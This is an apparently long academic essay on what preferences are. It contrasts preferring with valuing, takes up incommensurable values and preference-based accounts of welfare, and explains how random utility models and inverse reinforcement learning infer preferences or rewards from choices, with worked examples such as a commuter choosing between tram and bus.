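Defenders of purification can reply that they don't need a complete inner ranking. Hausman treats preferences only as evidence of what would benefit a person, and denies that satisfying them is what makes her life go well. An adviser can then discount evidence from situations in which people are known to judge badly. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel similarly propose to discard choices people made when they could not attend to the options or process the information. They would rank two options only when the comparison comes out the same way in all the remaining situations.

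This reply answers the charge that purification must assume a perfectly consistent agent, but it limits what the adviser can conclude. A typical student who owns the mug won't sell it for $5, while one who doesn't own it and is offered either the mug or $5 takes the money. Unless the adviser has an independent reason to distrust the choice made in one of these situations, she cannot say whether the student really prefers the mug or the money. On the dispositional view, both patterns are facts about the student, and anyone who knows whether he already owns the mug can predict what he will do.

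## How preferring differs from valuing

A student may ask seven dollars for a mug without caring much about it. If it broke, he might be annoyed for a minute and then forget it. He would react differently to losing a friend or his health. Philosophers who write about valuing try to explain what that difference is.

### Two accounts of valuing

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, distinguishes valuing something from merely believing that it is valuable. Many people believe that opera is valuable but never go, and would feel nothing if the opera house closed. Someone who values a friendship, by contrast, normally does all of the following:

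- She believes that the friendship is valuable.
- She is open to a range of emotions about it, such as pleasure when her friend does well and hurt if he deceives her.
- She experiences those emotions as deserved.
- She treats certain facts about the friendship as reasons to act. If her friend is ill, for example, she sees that as a reason to visit him.

Scheffler told Marshall in the interview *death afterlife justice and value* that his account of valuing rules out the view that valuing is simply a kind of desiring or believing. The account leaves open what makes a thing valuable. The reasons it involves are pro tanto, meaning they count in favour of an action but other reasons can outweigh them. According to the philosopher Tenen, Scheffler's account is about noninstrumental valuing, so it doesn't cover valuing a bus pass only because it gets you to work.

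Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Few people would be indifferent, so we must value some things other than our own experiences. He also thinks cancer researchers might lose much of their motivation, because a cure would help few people before the end. They might see less reason to continue, care less whether the work went well, or stop believing it was worth doing. A researcher who needed the salary could change in all three ways and still go to work every morning. Her choices would be the same, although she no longer valued the work.

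Elizabeth Anderson argues in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that we value goods in different ways, not only to different degrees. Piper's *Making Sense of Value* (1996) explains that, for Anderson, to value something for its own sake is to have a complex of favourable attitudes towards it. Each way of valuing has its own standards for what a person should notice, feel, want and do. Suppose a woman pays 200 to have her boiler repaired and 200 to have a photograph of her grandmother restored. The equal payments don't show that she would happily swap the boiler for a better one, but not the photograph for a sharper picture of somebody else's grandmother.

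Anderson adds that a person can value something in a particular way only in a society with shared norms for expressing that kind of regard. Piper accepts this for honouring someone, which depends heavily on public rituals such as applause, but not for valuing in general. She describes a television advertisement in which a man takes a woman to an expensive restaurant and gives her what looks like a ring box, with a clown-faced pin inside. He expresses his affection badly but may still feel it. Anderson herself says that people whose society has no adequate way to express their considered values should invent one. Piper replies that these people must already have those values before the norms exist. Her objection does not affect Anderson's main claim that we value things in different ways.

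On both accounts, valuing differs from preferring. A preference ranks one thing against another, but you can value a friendship without comparing it with anything. Most people also prefer a cold to pneumonia without valuing the cold. Someone who works all evening instead of visiting a sick friend may still value the friendship, feel bad about staying away and see a reason to go tomorrow. An ordinal ranking of her options for the evening shows only that she ranked visiting below working.

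### A smoker, a parent and a whim

Karl knows the risks of smoking and wishes he didn't smoke, but he does. On the choice reading, he prefers smoking to abstaining because he lights a cigarette when he could abstain. Hausman's account has the same result, although it describes preferences as evaluations. If Karl's ranking left out his craving, he would prefer to abstain but would still smoke, which the axiom of choice determination rules out. An economist could save the axiom by treating the craving as a constraint that makes abstaining impossible. But if Karl smokes less when cigarettes cost more, he evidently can abstain some of the time, so the craving has to affect his ranking instead.

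On Scheffler's account, Karl does not value smoking, since he neither believes it is worthwhile nor takes his craving as a reason to smoke. He may well value his health. He is relieved when a scan is clear, and he takes his doctor's warnings as reasons to stop even though he keeps smoking. A sceptic could say that his smoking shows how little he cares about his health. Piper thinks that someone who is never moved to act on a professed value either doesn't feel it deeply or holds it only in theory, but she denies that valuing must always lead to action. So the sceptic has a strong case if Karl has never tried to stop, but a weak one if he has quit three times and relapsed.

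Karl's wish can also be stated as a preference, as Sen's meta-rankings suggest. He would take a pill that ended the craving, so his full ranking might be:

1. no craving and no cigarette
2. a craving and a cigarette
3. a craving and no cigarette.

This ranking is consistent, and it predicts both that Karl smokes and that he would take the pill. But it has the same form as the ranking of someone with an itchy insect bite, who prefers having no itch to scratching one, and scratching one to leaving it alone. She may see nothing wrong with scratching, whereas Karl disapproves of his own smoking.

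Maria has two children, Leo and Ida, and refuses to say which she prefers. She can love them both without preferring one. Parental love, in Piper's examples, involves pride when children achieve something, alarm when they are in danger and a readiness to rescue them. Maria can have all of these attitudes towards each child without comparing the two.

Maria's choices don't reveal a ranking of her children either. If Leo's match and Ida's concert are on the same afternoon, she is choosing between events, and may go to whichever matters more to the child involved. Suppose she could save only one child from a fire, and would save whichever was nearer. By Clarke's definition, a person weakly prefers one option to another if she would choose it in at least one circumstance, so Maria weakly prefers each child to the other and is therefore indifferent between them. That attributes to her a comparison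 she refuses to make. Hausman can say, more accurately, that her ranking has a gap. But this doesn't distinguish Maria, who may think that ranking her children would be a failure of love, from a shopper who has not yet compared two brands of soap.

Hugo picks pistachio ice cream over lemon on a whim. He prefers pistachio on both the choice reading and Hausman's. If the whim tipped him towards pistachio, his ranking must include it, for the same reason that Karl's must include the craving. On Bradley's stricter view he has no preference, just as Jill had none when she walked home by the river. He may not have one on Guala's view either, if nothing lasting in him favours pistachio. Nor does he value pistachio in Scheffler's sense, because if it had run out, he would have taken lemon without feeling any loss.

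These cases show that we cannot infer from someone's total evaluation that she values what she ranks highest. They don't refute Hausman's account of what economists mean by preference, because an economist who wants to predict cigarette and ice cream sales should include cravings and whims.

### What a complete ranking does to incommensurable values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes three kinds of gaps in a person's ranking of options. Sometimes learning more or thinking harder would lead her to fill a gap in only one way. Sometimes she could fill it in several ways, and nothing determines which. She may also be unable to fill it because she cannot compare the advantages of the two options. For example, she may be unable to say whether she would rather lose one friend or two acquaintances.

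Philosophers call two goods incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and incomparable if neither is better and they are not equally good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, incomparability threatens rational choice, because someone choosing wants to know which option is best. Incommensurability is mostly of theoretical interest, since it means a theory should not put all values on one cardinal scale. Ordinal utility can therefore accommodate it, as somebody can rank a day at the beach above a day in a library without a unit that measures both. But if her ranking is complete, she cannot find any two options incomparable.

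Suppose Lena can train as a nurse (n) or as a violinist (v). After months of thought, she ranks neither above the other. An economist who assumes that her preferences are complete must conclude that she is indifferent. The nursing school then offers her a small grant. Nursing with the grant (n⁺) is clearly better than nursing without it, so if she was indifferent before, transitivity settles her choice:

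n⁺ ≻ n and n ∼ v, so n⁺ ≻ v.

Yet the grant may bring Lena no closer to a decision, which suggests that she was never indifferent. This does not prove that the two careers are incomparable, because one may be better for her by more than the grant is worth, and she may not have worked out which. Either way, an economist who records her as indifferent will wrongly predict that the grant will settle her choice.

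If Lena chooses the violin, she prefers it on the choice reading, even though she didn't find it clearly better. Anderson, by contrast, thinks reason permits either option when both make adequate but very different sense of what a person values. She denies that it makes sense to maximise the values of incommensurable goods. If Lena becomes a violinist, she can still value nursing and regret giving it up without concluding that she chose wrongly.

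A ranking can be complete without allowing every loss to be made up by more of something else. The person in an earlier example ranks bundles by bread and looks at wine only to break ties, so no amount of wine makes up for losing a crumb of bread. Someone who ranked friendship above money in the same way would give up any sum of money for the slightest improvement in a friendship, and hardly anyone would do that. If a person makes some trade-offs between the two and refuses others, an incomplete ranking may describe her better than one that puts a price on friendship or gives it strict priority.

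This matters for policy because cost-benefit analysts measure people's preferences by what they are willing to pay. If analysts ask residents what they would pay to save a woodland, some of those who give a figure will find the woodland and the money incomparable. Environmental economists disagree about how far environmental damage can be compared to a loss of money, according to the encyclopedia's entry on preferences.

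### From preference to welfare

Anderson (2001), in *Unstrapping the straitjacket of ‘preference’*, observes that economists use preference to ground their theories of behaviour, rationality and welfare. To use it for welfare, they need some connection between what people prefer and what is good for them. Some hold that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes her life go well. On this view, a preference is satisfied when what she prefers comes about, whether or not she feels satisfied.

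In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) reject that view because people often care about things other than their own good, and because false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them.

Hausman and McPherson nevertheless think that economists can use preferences as evidence of welfare, as long as people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what will benefit them. A careful buyer comparing washing machines probably meets both conditions. Nora, who refused the tobacco job on principle, fails the first, and Sam, who mistook wasabi for avocado cream, fails the second. Karl is well informed, but his choice of a cigarette is poor evidence that smoking is good for him, because he is giving in to a craving and not trying to benefit himself.

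Preferences can be evidence of welfare whatever welfare turns out to be, just as a high thermometer reading can be evidence of a fever without being the fever itself. But we trust thermometers because we can check them against something else. Sarch (2015) argues that Hausman and McPherson have yet to show that even self-interested preferences are reliable enough evidence of welfare, or that they are the best evidence available.

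Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, similarly objects that it is hard to check whether preferences track welfare without a theory of what welfare is. Hausman answers that we already know that health, happiness and enjoyment generally make people better off, and can use this knowledge without defining welfare. Fumagalli replies that such generalities don't help in the many cases where theories of welfare disagree. Hausman also acknowledges that people often fail to meet all his conditions together, so economists who follow him must leave many questions about welfare unanswered.

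Fumagalli favours the view that welfare consists in satisfying *informed* preferences, those that people can form with accurate information and careful judgement about their options. He contrasts them with actual preferences, which may rest on mistakes, and with ideal preferences, which a person would have if she knew everything relevant and could reason without limit. His standard is deliberately looser than the ideal one. Informed preferences can rest on incomplete information and be partly inconsistent, and how much a person needs to know may depend on the choice she faces.

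This looser standard helps Fumagalli answer Infante and colleagues, who accused economists of assuming a rational agent hidden inside each person. He argues that an economist can check whether preferences are informed and consistent without supposing that any particular mental process produced them. If people make some circular choices, she can often work from the rest, and many people revise a circular choice when someone points it out. If the price people put on something depends on how she asks, she can report a range. In the mug experiment, she might say the mug is worth about $3 to $7 to a typical student. That range would be enough to recommend a policy that provides mugs at $2 each, but not one at $5 each.

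Hausman's deeper objection is that preferring x does not *make* x better for someone, however well informed she is. Fumagalli answers that people who satisfy well-informed and consistent preferences tend to do better than people who satisfy ill-informed or inconsistent ones. This is plausible, but it supports Hausman at least as well, since we would expect the same tendency if satisfying informed preferences were only evidence of welfare. Fumagalli would need a further argument to show that welfare consists in satisfying them.

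He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about informed preferences for things that seem unrelated to a person's own welfare, but replies that rival theories face disputed cases too, and that defenders of informed preferences can take different positions on the disputed ones. But such preferences are common. Nora knows what both jobs involve and has thought carefully about them, so her preference for refusing the tobacco job is informed. If satisfying any informed preference made her better off, she could not sacrifice her welfare for a principle by refusing the job. A defender could count only her preferences about her own life, but the refusal is partly about that, since she doesn't want to be someone who helps sell cigarettes.

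Karl poses a different problem for the theory, because more information would not change his ranking. Fumagalli could exclude the craving by appealing to the requirement of careful judgement, since Karl judges that he should stop. But an adviser who excluded it on those grounds would be relying on what Karl thinks worthwhile and treats as a reason, which is much closer to what he values than to the ranking that leads him to smoke.

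## What a preference is in models of random choice

Karl ranks a craving with a cigarette above a craving without one. This ranking implies that he will smoke whenever he has a craving, but on some evenings he probably won't. People who face the same two options twice often choose differently, and no fixed ranking without ties can fit both choices. Economists therefore estimate how likely someone is to choose each option, usually with a random utility model. In this model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random amount, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. What we can learn from the estimates about anyone's preferences depends on what the random amount represents.

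### From random utility to the logit rule

Suppose a commuter can take the tram (A) or the bus (B). The fixed utilities are u_A and u_B, and the random parts, or noise, are ε_A and ε_B. She takes the tram when u_A + ε_A > u_B + ε_B. If d is the gap u_A − u_B, this is the same as

ε_B < ε_A + d.

To turn this into a probability, an economist has to assume a distribution for the noise. The usual choice is the extreme value distribution, under which the chance that ε is below t is exp(−e^(−t)), with independent noise for each option. If ε_A equals t, she takes the tram with probability exp(−e^(−(t+d))). Averaging this over all values of t, with each weighted by its density e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)), gives

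P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)(1 + e^(−d))) dt = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The last step substitutes s = e^(−t), which leaves the integral of exp(−s(1 + e^(−d))) from zero to infinity. Written out in full, the logit rule is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))).

If we write w = e^u for each option, the same rule becomes w_A/(w_A + w_B). Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who used it in 1952 to rank items from paired comparisons. AI researchers often use a version for any number of options, called Boltzmann rationality. In this version, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the choice's expected utility and β is a "rationality parameter" (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose any option, and as β grows she comes closer to always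 choosing the best one.

If the commuter takes the tram 75 percent of the time, the odds are three to one. Under the logit rule the odds equal e^d, so the gap d is ln 3, or about 1.1. A gap of zero would give 50 percent, and a gap of 2.2 would give 90 percent.

### Different ways to reach 75 percent

A transport planner has records of 100 choices, 75 of them for the tram. She will estimate a gap of 1.1 in each of these cases:

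- One commuter chose on 100 mornings. Her liking for the tram and the bus varies with her mood, and on 75 mornings she felt more like taking the tram.
- A hundred commuters chose once each. Seventy-five of them would always take the tram, and the other 25 would always take the bus.
- One commuter chose on 100 mornings and always preferred the tram. On half of them he wasn't paying attention and pressed a button on the ticket machine at random, so he bought a bus ticket on about 25.

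The planner can learn more by watching people choose again. The hundred commuters will all repeat their choices. The wavering commuter and the careless one will each switch about 37.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), if one morning doesn't affect the next. To tell these two apart, the planner could let them swap tickets after choosing. The careless commuter would swap his bus ticket for a tram ticket, while the wavering one would keep hers.

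The difference matters if the planner wants to predict the effect of a fare cut. If a cheaper ticket adds 1.1 to the utility of the bus, the logit rule predicts an even split between bus and tram. That may be right for the wavering commuter, but the careless one will keep taking the tram 75 percent of the time as long as he still prefers it, and the 75 loyal tram riders may not switch at all.

A person may also choose A 75 percent of the time without having a preference. In *Position*, a paper about people who rate AI systems' answers, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference for it. But they point out that random utility models do not distinguish this person from someone who has no attitude to either option, or someone who is responding to something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. Someone who always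 picks the option on the left will choose A 75 percent of the time if A is on the left that often.

Pooling different people's choices can be misleading. If we treated the votes of Guala's hiring committee as repeated choices by one person, that person would seem to have circular preferences, although no member does. Some economists attribute similar irregularities in experimental data to options that are hard to compare. In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) tested this explanation in two cases and found that differences between people were enough to explain the irregularities.

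### Sensations, odds and unseen tastes

The oldest of these interpretations is that people waver. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting by asking observers which of two specimens was better. He noted that an observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions, and concluded that each specimen produces an inner response that fluctuates around its most common value. His law did not depend on whether this response was "psychical, neural, chemical, or electrical".

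Thurstone defined his scale so that the responses to each specimen follow a normal curve. In his simplest case, two specimens are 0.95 units apart when 75 percent of the judgments favor one of them, where a unit is the standard deviation of the responses to one specimen. The logit rule gives 1.1 for the same data because it assumes a different curve and a different unit. Thurstone also extended his method from one observer who judges many times to a group whose members each judge once. He acknowledged that this required a further assumption, which he thought safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices", as the hundred loyal commuters are.

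In 1959 another psychologist, R. Duncan Luce, derived a similar rule without assuming that anything inside the person fluctuates. His axiom was, roughly, that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when other options become available. It follows that each option has a number v, and the probability of choosing it is its v divided by the sum of the v's on the menu. With v = e^u, this is the logit rule. Luce's numbers summarise how often people choose things, just as the utility functions in Houthakker's theorem summarise which things they choose.

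H. D. Block and the economist Jacob Marschak introduced both approaches to economics in 1960. They proved that every set of probabilities that satisfies Luce's axiom can come from a random utility model. They also asked which probabilities could come from people who always follow a ranking, even if it differs from person to person or from day to day. Suppose 90 percent choose A over B, 90 percent choose B over C, and 90 percent choose C over A. These shares add up to 2.7. But any single ranking matches at most two of the three choices, so no mixture of rankings can bring the total above 2. The hiring committee's shares, two thirds each time, add up to exactly 2. Observed choices can therefore contradict random utility models, much as Beth's purchases violated the weak axiom.

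Daniel McFadden, whose 1974 work made the logit model a standard tool in economics, interpreted the noise as influences on people's choices that the analyst cannot see. For example, a planner knows the fares and travel times, but not which commuters get travel-sick on buses. In *Quantal Choice Analysis*, McFadden (1976) explained that Thurstone's model appealed to economists because a person who draws a new utility function for every choice is "formally equivalent" to a population of people with different but fixed utility functions, from which an experimenter draws at random. Everyone in that population can have the stable preferences that economists traditionally assume. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that costs and other attributes determine a tipping point in the distribution of tastes. As the bus gets cheaper, the tipping point moves and more people switch to the bus.

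Even when a random utility model fits a population's choices, the people in it may not have stable preferences. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, proved that a population whose members do not maximise any preference can produce the same choices exactly when the preferences in the model are sufficiently uncorrelated.

### A red bus and a blue bus

Economists call Luce's axiom the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the standard objection to it, half the commuters in a town drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. The axiom requires the odds between the car and the blue bus to stay at one to one. Since the two buses are equally popular, each of the three options must now get a third of the commuters. The model thus predicts that adding the red bus will make a third of the drivers give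 up their cars. More plausibly, half the commuters will still drive and a quarter will take each bus.

Debreu raised an objection of this kind in 1960. The mistake arises because the logit model treats the noise for each option as independent. Someone who drives because she hates waiting at bus stops will hate waiting for a red bus as much as for a blue one, so the unobserved parts of the two buses' utilities are correlated.

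Replacing the extreme value distribution with independent normal noise does not fix the flaw. McFadden explains in his survey that any formula that uses only the options' average utilities and ignores how similar they are has the same flaw. He preferred models in which people's tastes for features vary. In his example, subjects choose between a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. Large differences in taste determine whether a subject wants the pony or a bicycle, and small amounts of noise determine which bicycle. In 1976 such models were impractical to compute for more than four options.

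Whether adding a duplicate should take customers from a different option also depends on where the noise comes from. If the ticket machine gets a second bus button, the careless commuter will accidentally press the tram button less often, so the share of his tickets that are for the tram falls from 75 to 67 percent, although his preferences have not changed.

### Utility in units of noise

Unlike a difference in ordinal utility, the gap of 1.1 measures how strongly the commuter prefers the tram, but only relative to the noise. In the Boltzmann version, the probability depends on β multiplied by the gap, so a gap of 1.1 with β = 1 fits her choices exactly as well as a gap of 11 with β = 0.1. Analysts usually decide which gap to use by assuming a fixed amount of noise.

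The assumption that noise is constant matters when comparing people. If one commuter takes the tram 75 percent of the time and another 90 percent, their estimated utility gaps are 1.1 and 2.2. The second may prefer the tram twice as strongly, or she may have the same preference and be half as erratic. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews evidence that the amount of noise probably varies between people, and even within one person.

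Assumptions about noise can also determine whether a theory seems to fit. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, cite a study in which alternatives to expected utility theory fit the data better than the theory itself when the analysts assumed constant noise, but not when they let the noise vary. Similarly, Lichtenstein and Slovic ruled out random slips as the explanation for preference reversals by assuming that everyone slips at the same rates. According to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), nearly all the reversals in the literature are compatible with stable preferences if the noise is symmetric and may differ between people with different preferences. This weakens the case that reversals show that preferences are constructed, but a hypothesis that allows so much freedom in the noise is also hard to refute.

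Without some assumption about the noise, we cannot tell which option has the higher utility. Suppose that on three mornings out of four, the tram is better for a commuter by 1. On the fourth it rains, and because the tram stop has no shelter, the bus is better by 5. She takes the tram 75 percent of the time, yet on average the bus is better by 0.5. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that if the noise can be lopsided in this way, any majority for one option is compatible with a higher average utility for the other.

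### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose to solve this problem by measuring how long people take to choose. In repeated experiments, people have decided faster when the options differed more in utility. The commuter should therefore choose the bus very quickly on rainy mornings, and a planner who timed her would have reason to suspect that her few bus choices reflect strong feelings.

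Suppose someone chooses x with probability p, which is more than one half. The authors prove that x has at least as much utility as y if, for every length of time t,

share of y choices made within t ≤ p/(1 − p) × share of x choices made within t.

For a 75 percent majority, p/(1 − p) is 3. If 20 percent of the commuter's tram choices take less than two seconds, the condition allows at most 60 percent of her bus choices to be that fast. Her rainy-day choices would break this condition, so the planner would draw no conclusion about which option has more utility. The condition always holds for the standard logit model. It also holds for drift-diffusion models, in which a person accumulates evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold.

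Response times can also reveal a person's preference between options she has not compared directly. If she chooses z over x slowly but z over y quickly, she probably likes z only a little more than x but much more than y, which suggests that she prefers x to y. This inference requires symmetric noise and a careful definition of "slow".

The method depends on people choosing faster when the difference in utility is larger, but the careless commuter may press the bus button quickly because he isn't thinking. An economist who accepts only choices as evidence could not use response times, but one who follows Clarke could use them in the same way as skin responses.

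### Randomising on purpose

Some people vary their choices deliberately. *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017) reports an experiment in which subjects answered some questions several times in a row, knowing the questions would be repeated. A large majority gave varying answers. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this, since they had answered the same question only a moment earlier.

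Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, ran a similar experiment with 109 students in Rome, who chose between pairs of lotteries. When four repetitions of a pair were scattered among other questions, students varied their answers for 34 percent of easy pairs and 38 percent of hard ones. When three repetitions came in a row, the figures were 20 and 27 percent. The researchers attribute the drop to reduced inattention and most of the remaining variation to deliberate mixing. Part of the drop may reflect the smaller number of repetitions, since the researchers counted a pair as varied if any answer differed. Students almost never varied their answers when one lottery was plainly better, such as a 20 percent chance of a prize instead of a 10 percent chance of the same prize. If they had been pressing buttons carelessly, their answers would have varied for these pairs too.

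In *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), Agranov and Ortoleva let subjects choose the odds of getting each of two options. One question offered a coin toss for $20 or nothing against a sure amount that rose from row to row. In each row, subjects could take either option or ask for a lottery between them, such as a 30 percent chance of getting the coin toss and a 70 percent chance of getting the sure amount. On average, they asked for a lottery when the sure amount was between $5.30 and $11.90. Of the 148 subjects, 79 percent randomised in at least one of the three questions of this type.

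Under expected utility theory, nobody should do this in more than one row, because someone who prefers the sure amount to the coin toss should also prefer it to any chance of getting the coin toss instead. Agranov and Ortoleva discuss two main explanations. Subjects may have complete preferences that rank a mixture of the two options above either one alone, or they may not know how to rank the options and leave the decision partly to chance. Answers to a questionnaire in an earlier study by other researchers mostly supported the second explanation. If it is right, a 75 percent share for the tram could come from someone who cannot rank the two options, as Lena could not rank nursing and the violin. The estimated gap of 1.1 would then represent a ranking that this person does not have.

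### Which kind of preference the noise requires

A choice can be a mistake only if the person has a preference that the choice fails to match. Anyone who interprets noise as error must therefore reject the view that preferences are actual choices. Clarke's definition in terms of hypothetical choices does not fit this interpretation well either, because it would count the careless commuter, who sometimes buys a bus ticket, as indifferent. A defender of the definition could consider only the choices the commuter would make while paying attention, but would then need to know something about his state of mind. Similarly, β measures how rational someone is only if her utilities are more than a summary of her choices.

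Luce's theory best fits the reading of a preference as a disposition to choose. On this view, saying that the commuter prefers the tram means that she takes it more often than not, and she makes no mistake on the days she takes the bus.

If she wavers, her preference could be a disposition that shows only some of the time, just as a loaded die has a lasting tendency to land on six but doesn't do so on every throw. A defender of the evaluative reading could say instead that she has a new ranking each morning, but this gives up Hausman's assumption that preferences are stable. We would also have to specify whether "she prefers the tram" refers to this morning's ranking, her most frequent ranking or her average utility, since these can conflict, as they do for the commuter with the unsheltered tram stop.

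McFadden's interpretation is compatible with any of these views, because each commuter may have a firm preference of any kind. But on his interpretation, the estimated gap describes how preferences are distributed among the commuters. It could be 1.1 even if every commuter cares intensely about whether they take the tram or the bus.

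## What inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour

A random utility model treats each choice in isolation, but people often choose an action for what it lets them do next. Mina might take the ferry home instead of the tram because she likes the walk from the dock. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to study such sequences of choices. They record what someone does and infer a reward function that would explain it, given an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward.

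### From a reward to a policy and back

Computer scientists describe a person's situation as a set of states and the actions she can take in each. Mina has three states: at the office, at the dock and at home. From the office she can take the ferry to the dock or the tram straight home. From the dock she can only walk home. The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ is p(s′|s, a). A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A policy specifies what she does in each state, or how likely she is to take each action.

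If Mina plans perfectly, she takes later rewards into account. The value of a state is the most she can expect to earn from there on:

V(s) = max over a of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V(s′)].

The sum runs over the possible next states, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and a computer searches for the policy that earns the most reward. IRL infers the reward from the policy, which helps when nobody knows how to write down a suitable reward, such as one for a robot that cleans tables.

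Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They described all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. If Mina takes the ferry, and we ignore discounting, the condition is

r(ferry) + r(walk) ≥ r(tram).

Rewards of zero everywhere satisfy every condition of this kind, because then no policy is better than any other. Ng and Russell therefore suggested choosing the reward that favours the observed policy over the alternatives by the widest margin. If we limit each of Mina's rewards to between −1 and 1, this gives 1 for the ferry, 1 for the walk and −1 for the tram. We would get the same numbers if she only slightly preferred the ferry, so the size of the gap comes from the method and doesn't measure the strength of her preference.

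The method also copes badly with people who don't always do the same thing. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the Boltzmann rule to whole routes instead. In their model, the probability that a driver takes a route is proportional to e^R, where R is the route's total reward. R is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. A computer finds the weights in four steps:

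1. It averages the features of the routes that drivers really took.
2. It starts from a guess at the weights and calculates how probable each route would be.
3. It calculates the average features that these probabilities imply.
4. It adjusts the weights and returns to step 2 until the two averages match. If real drivers turn left less often than the model predicts, for example, it lowers the weight on left turns.

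Many sets of probabilities would match the averages. This one has the greatest entropy, which means roughly that it makes some routes more probable than others only as far as matching the averages requires.

Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to trips by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and tested it on 7,403 other trips. On 53 percent of these, the predicted route matched at least 90 percent of the distance driven. A model that always predicted the fastest route reached that level of accuracy on 43 percent. The weights describe the drivers' "collective utility function", so they may not fit any one driver.

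Ziebart and colleagues' model applies the rule to whole routes, while earlier models applied it at each junction. Suppose three routes are equally rewarding, and two of them share their first stretch of road. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third. The earlier models give the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues treat this uneven split as a bias, but the example of the red and blue buses suggests that the earlier models may do better when two routes are nearly identical.

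Economists had been estimating similar models since the 1980s under the name "dynamic discrete choice". Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived at nearly the same formulas but interpret the noise differently. Economists usually attribute it to things the person can see and the researcher can't. Some IRL researchers treat it as error, and others build a preference for varying one's actions into the model. Rawat and Rust doubt that people value such variety for its own sake.

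### How far the parallel with Afriat goes

Afriat's theorem also starts with choices and ends with a function that they maximise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses the theorem as a method of IRL. Its main example is a hostile radar that adjusts its signals as a drone manoeuvres. An observer can treat the manoeuvres as prices and the radar's responses as purchases, test whether any utility function fits, and, if one does, construct a family of functions that fit.

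In both methods, the researcher looks for numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities, and usually finds many solutions. Afriat's theorem has two advantages. It tests whether the agent maximises anything, whereas classical IRL assumes that it does. It also rules out constant functions by assuming that more is better, which an IRL researcher can't assume about left turns or ferry rides.

The parallel fails because Beth's receipt lists what she got, whereas what Mina gets from boarding the ferry depends on what happens afterwards. The researcher has to assume something about what Mina expects to happen, how well she plans and why her choices vary. The argument from belief therefore applies to IRL too, and researchers usually avoid it by assuming that people's expectations match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that even methods that never estimate those probabilities rely on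 this assumption.

Researchers can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers assumed that a server's reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This let them estimate how the servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chances, and they attributed the servers' poor choices to distorted beliefs.

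### Rewards that behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose we know that Mina's beliefs are correct, that she plans perfectly and that the noise follows the logit rule. She takes the ferry on 73 percent of evenings, which means that the ferry and the walk together are worth 1 more than the tram. These three reward functions all fit:

| | Likes the ferry | Likes the walk | Logarithm of how often she takes each action |
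|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 2 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Walk from the dock | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tram | 1 | 1 | −1.31 |
| Ferry plus walk, minus tram | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We can turn any of these into the others by choosing a number h(s) for each state and setting

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) h(s′) − h(s).

Setting h to −2 at the dock and 0 elsewhere turns the first column into the second. This takes 2 from the ferry, which leads to the dock, and adds 2 to the walk, which leads away from it. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that this is essentially the only ambiguity left when the transition probabilities and the discount factor are fixed.

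More data of the same kind won't remove the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards remain possible even with unlimited data, both for demonstrations and for comparisons between sequences of actions. They also examined how much the ambiguity matters for different uses. It is harmless if we only want to predict Mina's trips as things stand. But if the ferry company moves its stop to her front door, so that there is no walk, the ferry is still better than the tram by 2 to 1 if she likes the ferry, while the tram is better by 1 to 0 if she likes the walk.

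Watching her after the change would help us tell which she likes. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in each. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a method for choosing which environments to observe, so that researchers need few demonstrations.

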